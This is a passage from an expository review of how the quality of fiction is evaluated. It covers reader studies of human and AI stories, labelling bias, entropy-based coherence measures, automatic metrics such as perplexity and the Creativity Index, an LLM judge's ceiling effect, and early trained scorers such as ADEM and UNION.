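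The study's most encouraging result is a Pearson correlation of 0.69 between the experts' totals, the number of tests out of 14 that each story passed. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this strong agreement. But *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and machine stories about 3, so two experts who both noticed that difference would have correlated totals even if they disagreed about every machine story. A developer comparing two versions of one model needs readers who agree about stories of similar quality, and the 0.69 correlation is not evidence that these experts do.

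### The Villanova study

Lay readers of newer stories have reached the opposite verdict. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, published an experiment in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they recruited 1,682 adults and gave each person one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told some readers the truth about who wrote their story and misled others, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

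Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones. Believing that a person had written the story added about 3% to the ratings. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT stories that readers believed to be human, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports.

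In two further experiments, 905 people read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written each one. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. *Bot or not*, the preprint of the study, describes this as no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not.

The number of readers makes the result look more general than it is. With 1,682 people, the researchers could estimate precisely how well readers liked these six stories. But three stories are a very small sample of human fiction, and three better human stories might have reversed the result. Having each person read a different story would give much better evidence about human and machine fiction in general, though weaker evidence about any single story.

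An informal test with stronger human writers had a similar outcome. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked the public to rate short pieces by AI and by professional authors, including himself. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, 964 people voted, an AI story was rated highest, and the AI stories had the higher average rating. As a group, the voters correctly identified the origin of three stories, got three wrong and were undecided about two.

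This evidence doesn't establish that experts like human fiction and the public likes machine fiction. The *New Yorker* and Villanova comparisons used different models and human stories, as well as different readers, and about three years of progress separated the models. Giving both groups the same stories without labels would isolate the effect of the readers.

### How an author's name changes a rating

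The label effect that Sears and Weisberg found is well established. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT. The researchers varied the narrator, the emotional tone and whether the characters were humans, animals or robots. Readers who thought a machine had written the text consistently gave it lower ratings.

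The effect of labelling a story as AI-written may depend on its genre. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) told readers that human-written stories were by an AI. This made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction, but not in science fiction. Labels also affect how people judge single sentences. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

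Readers can rate a story lower without losing interest in it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI, then measured how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered people's assessments of the story, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in how long they read or how much they would pay. Readers may mark a story down because they disapprove of how it was made, but still want to finish it.

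Hiding the author when collecting training data works only if raters can't guess whether a machine wrote the story. In the *Art or Artifice?* study, the experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, so many of their judgements may include some penalty for machine authorship. A penalty like the 3% found at Villanova could not explain a difference of 55 percentage points or more in pass rates, but it could easily decide a close comparison. A metric trained on such judgements might then learn to mark down phrases that readers associate with machines, even when a person wrote them. Researchers can at least ask raters to guess the author after rating each story, and check whether the guesses predict the ratings.

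### Fabula Entropy Indexing

Some of these problems come from asking for an opinion. "Coherent" means different things to different readers, as the low agreement on the first *Art or Artifice?* test suggests. In *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021) avoided the word by asking readers factual questions about the story and measuring how far their answers agreed. The fabula is the full sequence of events in the story's world, including those the reader has to infer. Answers should agree more when the story is coherent, because readers can build similar pictures of that world instead of having to guess.

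The measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share $p$ of readers answers "yes" to a question, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy of the answers to a question is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when readers split evenly. The story's index is the average entropy over all its questions, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answers. A lower index means a more coherent story. For example, if all ten readers say "yes" to the first of three questions, nine to the second and five to the third, the entropies are 0, 0.47 and 1, and the index is 0.49.

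Castricato and colleagues defined two versions of the index. Entropy of transitional coherence uses questions that span a major event in the plot, such as whether an object has changed hands since the previous line. It should rise, for example, if a character hammers in a nail and the story later reveals that he never held a hammer. Entropy of world coherence uses questions about descriptions. For example, readers may disagree about a man's height if the story calls him short but he hits his head on the top of a door frame.

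To test the idea, the researchers damaged coherent stories and checked whether the index rose. For world coherence, they took nine passages of up to ten lines by writers such as Tolstoy, Rumi and Gibran, and had four people swap some adjectives and adverbs for their opposites. For transitional coherence, they built nine plot outlines from *Plotto*, a catalogue of plot points that lists which ones can follow which, and then shuffled three consecutive points, so that in one outline a burglar gets away with a crime before he is born.

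Hired writers used templates to write 10 to 15 questions per story, and 180 people answered them for $20 an hour. Each person read three stories, either all original or all damaged, so each version of a story had about 15 readers. Average entropy was lower for the original stories in both tests. Castricato and colleagues gave no significance test because they said none is defined for entropy, but they could have checked how often randomly swapping the labels "original" and "damaged" produced as large a difference. This check would have been useful because each group had only nine stories.

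A more basic problem is that the index misses incoherence that readers agree on. One of the question templates asks whether the events in one line contradict those in another. If a contradiction is so blatant that every reader answers "yes", the entropy is 0, the same as for a perfectly coherent story. The index can also penalise good writing. If a ghost story never reveals whether the ghost was real, readers may split evenly on that question, as the author intended. The method therefore suits plain, short stories best, and Castricato and colleagues validated it only on stories of ten sentences or fewer.

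The index also takes work to use, because every new story needs its own questions. World coherence can be measured only in stories with enough description to ask about. The index is most useful for comparing a few story-writing systems, and much less useful for labelling thousands of stories to train a metric.

### Ratings, choices, votes and edits

Most training data for story metrics comes from four kinds of human response, which record different things.

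| Source | What it records | Price | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How good one reader says a text is, overall or on one aspect | From about $2 for a crowd task to $20 per expert reading | Readers use the scale and its terms differently |
| Pairwise choices | Which of two texts a reader prefers | Two readings for a single choice, less when readers rank several texts | The size of the difference is lost, and both texts may be bad |
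| Votes | How many people chose to show approval | Almost nothing if a website already collects them | Early or prominent texts get more votes, and voters select themselves |
| Edits | What a reader changed in the text | High, because the reader must also write | The changes reflect the editor's own style and effort |

Ratings are most informative when readers use the scale in the same way, which they rarely do. Suppose one reader gives two stories 5 and 4, while a stricter reader gives them 3 and 2. Both readers prefer the first story, even though their ratings differ by two points. A pairwise choice would record that preference, but not that the stricter reader thought both stories mediocre.

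Ranking lowers the cost of each preference pair, because a reader who ranks four stories implicitly compares six pairs. The 36 rankings in *Art or Artifice?* thus contain 216 preference pairs. Payments for the study's assessments totalled about $2,880, or about $13 per pair, though that money also bought 2,016 yes-or-no answers with written reasons. Half of the pairs set a *New Yorker* story against a machine's. A metric trained on these pairs could do well by learning to recognise professional human writing, without learning what makes one machine story better than another.

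Votes are the only one of the four that is easy to collect in very large numbers. Reddit readers vote on stories for their own reasons, without pay. But a story posted an hour after the prompt may get more votes than one posted a day later just because more people saw it. LitBench, a collection of preference pairs made from such votes, filters them to reduce this problem. Votes also reflect only the tastes of the people who choose to vote. Lawrence's 964 voters were probably keener on fantasy than the general public, and many must have voted because they already knew his books.

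Researchers have also measured the quality of stories by how much people edit them. According to Castricato and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2013) let people add, delete and reorder sentences in machine-written stories and counted the changes, taking fewer changes to mean a better story. In the Storium project, Akoury and colleagues (2020) had people edit machine-written continuations of stories and measured the share of the text that remained. This share correlated strongly with ratings of coherence.

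Unlike a score, an edit shows where the problem is, and it gives researchers two versions of the same passage to use as a preference pair. Counting edits as a measure of quality is riskier, because an editor might fix every small fault in a promising story and leave a hopeless one alone, which would make the hopeless story look better.

### Whether disagreement is noise or taste

All of these methods produce disagreement, and someone has to decide what to do with it. The usual practice is to average. The case for averaging is strongest if each reader's score is the story's true quality plus a random error, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the scores of two readers typically have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ readers is given by the Spearman-Brown formula:

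$$R_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, three readers give a reliability of 0.56, and ten give 0.81. The experts in *Art or Artifice?*, whose totals correlated at 0.69, reach 0.87 with three readers. On this view, paying for more readers mostly solves the problem of disagreement.

A lot of disagreement between raters is noise rather than a difference in literary preference. The workers who failed the planted question were reading carelessly, and some raters took "coherent" to mean "grammatical" because the questionnaire didn't define it. A metric trained to reproduce their answers would learn these errors.

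But the formula assumes that all readers are trying to measure the same thing. If half of them love a story and half hate it, the average of a hundred ratings will be very precise but describe none of the readers. A metric trained on such averages would also tend to give higher scores to stories that nobody minds. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted in Il Foglio, similarly thinks that the models themselves learn to be "average, inoffensive and accommodating".

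In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) hypothesise that differences in readers' tastes explain much of the conflict between studies of AI fiction. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, including critics, students and members of the public, to examine how readers' preferences relate to features of the texts. If they are right, a study's findings about the quality of machine fiction depend heavily on which readers the researchers recruited, and no single answer holds for all readers.

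Asking readers to rate the same stories twice could help separate noise from differences between readers. If a reader gives a story 5 in March and 2 in May, much of the variation is noise. If each reader gives the same score both times but the readers disagree with each other, the variation comes from differences between them. Researchers seldom collect repeated ratings, probably because doing so doubles the cost and people may remember their first answer.

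Whether disagreement between readers is noise probably also depends on the aspect being judged. Whether a character who sold his only car can drive it to work the next day is mostly a question of attention, so it makes sense to average the answers or have a careful reader settle it. Whether the ending was moving is much more a question of taste. If a dataset keeps every reader's score, with an anonymous code for each reader, researchers can either average the scores or fit an evaluator to an individual reader. Publishing only the averages treats the differences as noise and rules out the second use.

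## Coherence and novelty computed by formula

Because human judgements are expensive, many researchers score stories with fixed formulas. The formulas need only the text and, in some cases, a language model or a collection of other texts. They are also the baseline for trained metrics, since collecting thousands of ratings has little point if the metric fitted to them does no better than counting repeated words.

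### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the story and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \cdot \frac{1}{p_2} \cdots \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

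Some researchers take high perplexity as a sign of creativity, because the wording is unexpected, while others take it as a sign of incoherence. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025), for example, scores chains of events for coherence by the probability a language model assigns them. Each interpretation is sometimes right, because a plot twist and a typing error both make the next token hard to predict. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality either, since a model would easily predict the repeated sentence in "We had a great time. We had a great time."

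Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared 150 plots by people, which they labelled creative, with 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative. The average perplexity was 7.03 for the human plots and 7.36 for the machine plots, with standard deviations of about 4. The difference is tiny compared with the standard deviations, and if higher perplexity indicated creativity, the human plots should have had the higher average.

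### Distinct n-grams

The Distinct score is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. "We had a great time" has five different words out of five and scores 1. Written twice, it has five different words out of ten and scores 0.5. The score catches crude repetition, but a random list of different words also scores 1.

It also penalises length, because a writer soon runs out of new words and has to reuse "the" and "she". Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed dividing by the number of different words to expect from a text of that length:

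$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. In this formula, N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. The expected number assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on replies from ten dialogue systems, not on stories. Its Spearman correlation with crowd workers' diversity ratings was 0.62 on one of two datasets, compared with 0.42 for the original score. On the other dataset, the correlation improved only from 0.62 to 0.65.

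The correction does very little for a single short story. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues used in their simulations, a 500-token text is expected to contain about 496 different tokens. Dividing by 496 instead of 500 changes the score by less than 1%, so the penalty for length remains. The correction matters for large pools of text, where the expected number is much smaller than the total, about 14,700 for 20,000 tokens.

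### Surprise as distance between sentences

Other formulas use embeddings, which can represent whole sentences as well as words. The distance between two embeddings is usually 1 minus their cosine similarity. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and can in theory reach 2. One common surprise score is the average distance between consecutive fragments of the story, often sentences:

$$\text{Surprise} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} d(s_i, s_{i+1})$$

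An invented four-sentence story shows what can go wrong:

- A: Mina found a stamp in an old coat.
- B: She stuck it on a letter to her brother.
- C: The letter came back a week later.
- D: Her brother had moved without telling anyone.

Suppose the distances are 0.3 between A and B, 0.2 between B and C, 0.4 between C and D, 0.5 between A and C, 0.6 between B and D, and 0.8 between A and D.

| Order | Distances between neighbours | Surprise |
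|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (as written) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C, A, D, B (shuffled) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| D, C, B, A (backwards) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.30 |

Shuffling the sentences more than doubles the surprise score, even though the letter now comes back before Mina has found the stamp. Reversing the story doesn't change the score, because the distance between two sentences is the same in either direction. A score that averages the distances between all pairs of sentences would be 0.47 in every order, so it could not detect shuffling.

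*Skeleton-based Coherence Modeling in Narratives* (2026) averages the similarity of consecutive sentences and treats the result as coherence. If the coherence and surprise scores use the same cosine similarity, coherence is 1 minus surprise. The story as written gets 0.70 for coherence and the shuffled one gets 0.37, so the score ranks them correctly. But any edit that raises one score must lower the other by the same amount, so no story can score high on both.

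Good mysteries, however, are both coherent and surprising. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* separates weak surprise, where readers have almost no idea of the outcome, from strong surprise, where the story has misled them. With four suspects, a reader who has no idea gives the culprit a probability of 1/4, so the surprise is 2 bits ($-\log_2 \tfrac14$). If the story has misled the reader into giving the culprit a probability of only 1/16, the surprise is 4 bits. Strong surprise need not ruin coherence, because the solution can still make sense in hindsight. Average sentence distance does not take suspects or readers' expectations into account.

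Shuffling is also a standard test of coherence scores, since the original text should score higher than a shuffled copy. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) found that language models mostly passed without special training when all the sentences were shuffled, but did worse when the sentences were shuffled in blocks. It warned that a model trained on the test probably learns to recognise shuffling rather than coherence. Few bad stories have their sentences in random order, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

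### Novelty as distance from other stories

The same distances can measure novelty. The direct way is to represent each story by one embedding and average its distance from M other stories:

$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d(s, s_j)$$

A story that ignores its prompt will usually get a high novelty score because it differs from all the stories that follow the prompt. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which uses automatic novelty scores, acknowledges that distance between embeddings need not mean originality and that text length may affect the results.

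An indirect version is still in use. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) takes the dominant terms in a story, averages the distances between all pairs of them, and compares the result with the whole collection. The score depends on the gap between two averages:

$$\left|D(\text{story}) - D(\text{collection})\right|$$

This novelty score compares how widely the stories' vocabularies range, not what the stories are about. Suppose every story in a collection is about soldiers except one about beekeeping. If the beekeeping terms are, on average, as far from each other as the military ones, the beekeeping story gets a novelty score of zero. A story with an unusually narrow vocabulary can also score as novel, because the average distance between its terms differs from the collection's.

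Lu, Liu and colleagues tried to measure ideas more directly by having a language model extract five core concepts from each text and averaging the distances between them. The average was 0.447 for 30 human plots and 0.421 for 30 machine plots. The standard deviation for machine plots was 0.084, so the score could not reliably separate the two groups. Unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems both averaged 0.402.

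### The Creativity Index

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, based it on L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words found in a web collection. The index adds up the L-uniqueness for a range of lengths, such as 5 to 12:

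$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{L=5}^{12} \text{uniq}(x, L)$$

Suppose the first seven words of a 20-word sentence appear together on the web, and no other run of five or more words does. For L = 5, 6 and 7, seven of the 20 words are in a matching run, so uniqueness is 0.65. For L = 8 to 12, the run is too short to count, so uniqueness is 1. The total is 3 × 0.65 + 5 × 1 = 6.95, out of a possible 8.

A 500-word story contains more than 120,000 runs of five or more words. The search algorithm avoids checking them all by finding the longest match from each starting word and reusing that result for the next word. This takes at most 1,000 lookups. The algorithm can also match close paraphrases by measuring distances between word embeddings.

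Across novels, poems and speeches, the index averaged 66.2% higher for professional writers and historical figures than for language models of the time, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2. It also varied among human authors, with *The Hunger Games*, for example, scoring 35.4% higher than *Twilight*.

The result depends heavily on the web collection. A text that is already in it scores zero, so Lu, Sclar and colleagues removed copies and quotations of older human works from the collection before scoring those works. New models may have learned phrases from texts that the collection lacks, which makes their writing look more original than it is. For GPT-4, the researchers therefore built a substitute collection from the output of other models.

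The index also depends on the range of lengths included. Lu, Liu and colleagues reported it as an average between 0 and 1. Using one web collection, they found a gap of 0.18 between human and machine plots at L = 5, but only 0.05 when they averaged over lengths from 5 to 11. Longer runs rarely appear on the web, whether a person or a machine wrote them, so including them pushes every text's score towards the maximum.

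Studies that count rare phrases can also reach opposite conclusions. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that training models on human preferences lowered their index by 30.1%, or by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted as matches. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Padmakumar and colleagues, which found that such training raised novelty. Padmakumar's measure also rewards quality, which may explain the disagreement.

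A more basic problem is that the index may detect machine authorship rather than creativity. Lu, Sclar and colleagues used it to detect machine-written text, and it outperformed an established detector. Saakyan and colleagues found that it predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred, but each pair contained one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model. Once they included a language-model judge's count of novel expressions, the index no longer contributed significantly to the prediction.

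Rare phrasing also seems to be a worse sign in machine text than in human text. Saakyan and colleagues found that in passages by two open models, the rarer an expression was, the less likely writers were to think it fitted its context. They found no such relationship in human-written passages. One of their examples from GPT-5 is a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs".

### What happened when readers rated 200 stories

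Tutone and colleagues tested seven automatic scores and a language-model judge on the same 200 stories. They drew 100 human stories at random from WritingPrompts and gave another 100 premises from the collection to five language models (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2), which each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words. Readers who didn't know the source rated the stories from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on eleven aspects, including overall creativity.

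Three of the seven scores measure repeated grammar. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and looked for recurring patterns.

| Score | What it measures | Relation to readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | Phrases not found on the web | 0.07 with creativity, at most 0.11 with any aspect |
| Perplexity | Unpredictable wording | Weakly negative, down to -0.23 with effectiveness |
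| EAD | Varied vocabulary | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value; not significant |
| Sentence diversity | Average distance between all pairs of sentences | Negative with creativity |
| Compression ratio | How far a file of the parts of speech shrinks when compressed | 0.29 with elaboration |
| Template rate | Share of words in common grammatical patterns | Weakly negative with creativity in human stories |
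| Templates per token | How densely those patterns overlap | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value; not significant |

The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, is between repetitive grammar and elaboration, the richness of a story's detail. Tutone and colleagues suggest this is because descriptive writing often uses parallel sentences. Length could be a simpler explanation, because longer texts usually compress better and have more room for detail.

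Noisy ratings alone probably don't explain the Creativity Index's low correlation of 0.07. The 115 readers gave 441 sets of ratings, an average of 2.21 per story. If two readers' scores typically correlate at 0.3, the average of 2.21 readers has a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect metric would correlate with it at only about 0.70. Correcting for this raises 0.07 to 0.10. Chance also matters, since with 200 stories a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way.

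The web collection may have distorted the result more. Tutone and colleagues used RedPajama, which is much older than the models they tested and may contain some of the Reddit stories. Their description of the index doesn't mention removing copies. However, the index also showed no useful correlation when they analysed only the AI stories, which can't have been in the collection.

Translation could also have hidden differences in style that the automatic scores pick up. Every story was available in English and Italian, and 105 of the 115 readers were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was judging a human plot in a language model's prose.

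### The judge's ceiling

The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Tutone and colleagues asked it about each aspect separately, because in early trials its scores for different aspects were too similar when it gave them all at once. They repeated the process three times. The average scores were as follows:

| Aspect | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
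|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
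| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks on six aspects, including creativity and originality, so it could not help anyone choose the most creative one. Readers saw much smaller differences between the two groups. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in favour of the AI stories.

Because scores for the AI stories barely varied, Tutone and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with readers on the human stories alone. The Kendall correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's surprise scores barely predicted the readers' scores. The judge's creativity ratings were also uncorrelated with its surprise ratings, whereas readers found surprising stories more creative.

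The researchers also computed each story's perplexity under the same Llama model, which measures how hard the text is for the model to predict. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores from the model on all eleven aspects, including surprise. A model's perplexity and its surprise ratings are therefore not interchangeable.

Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for AI stories self-preference, but "a preference for machine-written text" would be more accurate, because the judge, Llama, had written none of the stories. The instructions may also have contributed to the ceiling. The judge was supposed to give a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of an aspect, which a competent story can show without being excellent. The published template has a slot for the story but none for the prompt, so the judge may have rated usefulness, defined as fit to the prompt,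 without seeing the prompt.

The study tested one language-model judge on short Reddit-style fiction from a single prompt source. With the instructions it was given, the model was a poor substitute for the study's readers. This result may not apply to language-model judges in general, since a stronger model or a task that compares two stories might do better. The evidence against the formulas is stronger because several other studies found similar weaknesses with different texts.

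### Where the formulas have done better

An earlier study, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas in 2024, gave such formulas more support. It compared five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 language models, written around cue words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The models' stories were more complex in style but scored lower on formulas for novelty, surprise and diversity. Experts' ratings generally agreed with the formulas, while non-experts and language-model judges rated the models' stories as more creative.

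The two studies are compatible because a score can separate two groups of stories without ranking the stories within each group. The 2024 gap may also have closed, since Tutone and colleagues used much newer models. Most of their readers were not experts, so an expert panel might have agreed more with the formulas.

The best result for a formula comes from a psychology paper, *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* by Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022), which scores a story by the semantic distances between its words. According to *Creativity supports learning through associative thinking*, this score explained up to 72% of the variation in human creativity ratings (a correlation of about 0.85). *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* describes a version of the score that compares only successive words instead of all pairs.

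This is very different from the negative correlation that Tutone and colleagues found for distances between sentences. The task may explain much of the contrast. In the psychology task, people typically have a few minutes to write about five sentences using three given words. Some bring in distant ideas and others write the obvious story, so the range of ideas probably varies a lot between writers. Greater length could also raise both the score and the ratings. A trained metric must therefore beat a strong formula on these very short stories, while on WritingPrompts stories almost any real agreement with readers would be an improvement.

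## Early trained metrics based on ratings and on damaged stories

Trained story metrics began as parts of story-writing programs. *Learning to Tell Tales* (McIntyre and Lapata, 2009) described a program that wrote short children's stories. It built many candidate stories from statistics about which actions go together. To choose among them, McIntyre and Lapata trained one ranking model for interest and another for coherence. Together, the two models form one of the earliest trainable metrics to cover more than one aspect of a story.

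For the interest model, 55 people rated 40 of Aesop's fables. The researchers then looked for countable features that correlated with the ratings. The best predictor was the number of grammatical objects in a fable, followed by the number of nouns. Together, the best predictors had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, but the researchers measured this on the same fables they had used to choose the predictors. According to *Quality Signals in Generated Stories* (Sagarkar, Wieting and colleagues, 2018), the program used a method based on shuffled sentences for coherence. It therefore combined learning from ratings with learning from damaged text, which were mostly developed separately in later metrics.

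In the same year, Zhu, Xu and Khot (2009), in *How Creative is Your Writing?*, showed that a computer could partly predict people's creativity ratings of single sentences written around a keyword. Wang, Chen and Li (2017), in *Predicting the Quality of Short Narratives from Social Media*, used a larger dataset to train neural networks to predict how many upvotes a story would get on the question-and-answer website Quora. The networks did 18% better than a random forest, a standard statistical method, but the researchers warned that upvotes also depend on how prominently Quora displays a story.

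### Scoring the next sentence of a story

To train their metric, Sagarkar and colleagues showed crowd workers the first three or four sentences of a ROCStories story and one candidate for the next sentence. Two workers rated each of 4,586 candidates from 1 to 10 for overall quality, relevance to the story so far, and interest. At 8 cents per candidate for each worker, the ratings cost about $730.

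Half of the candidates came from neural networks, a quarter were the original sentences, and a quarter were human-written sentences that a program took from similar stories.

| Source of the sentence | Overall | Relevance | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | 7.22 | 8.05 | 6.33 |
| A similar human story | 5.68 | 4.93 | 5.15 |
| The best of four neural methods | 4.61 | 4.39 | 4.02 |

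The researchers trained a small neural network on 3,386 of the candidates to predict all three ratings at once. Its input included embeddings of the story and the candidate, along with hand-made features. The features included how rare the candidate's words were, how often they occurred near the story's words in 1.6 million personal stories from blogs, the candidate's length, and whether it mentioned characters already in the story. On 600 new candidates, the predictions had Spearman correlations with the ratings of 0.59 for overall quality, 0.56 for relevance and 0.53 for interest.

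These correlations were high for the time, but the network may mostly have learned to recognise human writing. On the training and validation data, a yes-or-no feature recording whether a person had written the sentence had a correlation of 0.60 with overall quality. A version of the network that saw only the candidate sentence, without the preceding story, still reached a correlation of 0.46 for relevance. Judging whether a sentence fits a story requires seeing the story, so this version must have relied on other clues, such as the broken grammar of many neural outputs.

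In one published example, a lighter version of the scorer wrongly rated a borrowed sentence as more relevant than a story's original ending. In the story, a tennis player called Tripp hires a coach and perfects his topspin. The scorer predicted a relevance of 6.16 for the original ending, which says that his game improved even more. It predicted 7.14 for the borrowed sentence, which is about the backhand of Lyn, who isn't in the story.

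Sagarkar and colleagues suggested using the scorer to train story generators, but warned that a generator could "game" it by optimising the predicted score directly. They recommended checking the results with a small human evaluation.

### ADEM and the reversed replies

Research on chatbots had already produced a similar metric and clearly shown how such metrics fail. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers rate the appropriateness of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, written by three chatbot systems and by people. They then trained ADEM ("automatic dialogue evaluation model") on these ratings.

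ADEM turns the conversation, a human reference reply and the reply under evaluation into embeddings, also called vectors. It then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbf{c}\cdot M\mathbf{v} \; + \; \mathbf{r}\cdot N\mathbf{v} \; - \; \alpha\Big)$$

The vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ represent the conversation, the reference and the reply. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. $M$ and $N$ are tables of numbers that training adjusts to minimize the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ratings. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the initial scores on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply scores well if its vector, once adjusted by $M$ and $N$, resembles those of the conversation and the reference.

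On 616 test replies, ADEM's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a version of BLEU. The correlation fell to an average of 0.15 when Lowe and colleagues tested ADEM on replies from a source they had left out of the training data. Some drop is expected because replies from a single source vary less in quality, but a developer evaluating a new chatbot would also be using ADEM on a source missing from its training data.

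In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then made simple changes to replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. They also used the original reply as the reference, so before any changes, ADEM was comparing each reply with an exact copy of itself.

| Reply | Average ADEM score | Share scoring higher than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
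| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the words in a reply raised its score about as often as it lowered it. One stock phrase scored higher than the good human reply 87% of the time, whatever the conversation was about.

The formula partly explains these results. For a given conversation and reference, the score reduces to $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} - b$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the reply's vector and $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$ are fixed. The score therefore depends only on how far $\mathbf{v}$ extends in one direction. If the vector of a nonsensical reply lies halfway between those of two good replies, its score is halfway between theirs. The vectors were also bunched closely together. Lowe and colleagues had noticed that ADEM's scores were cautious partly because squared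 error penalizes large mistakes heavily, which makes predictions near the average safest.

Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. ADEM gave these replies an average of 3.93, but human annotators gave a sample of 250 of them an average of 1.9 out of 5. The ordinary test set could not have revealed the problem with word order, because even bad chatbots rarely produce replies with the words in reverse order.

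### How UNION makes bad stories

A few thousand ratings are not much data for learning what makes a story good, and whole stories cost more to rate than single sentences. Guan and Huang trained UNION without ratings. They used human-written stories as good examples and had a program damage copies of them to make bad ones. Because no one had to label the stories, they could train on 88,344 from ROCStories or 272,600 from WritingPrompts, with an equal number of damaged ones.

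Machine-written stories could have served as the bad examples, but a classifier trained on them might learn patterns specific to particular generators instead of general faults. When one was trained this way for comparison, its scores had correlations with readers' judgments of only 0.06 on ROCStories and -0.02 on WritingPrompts.

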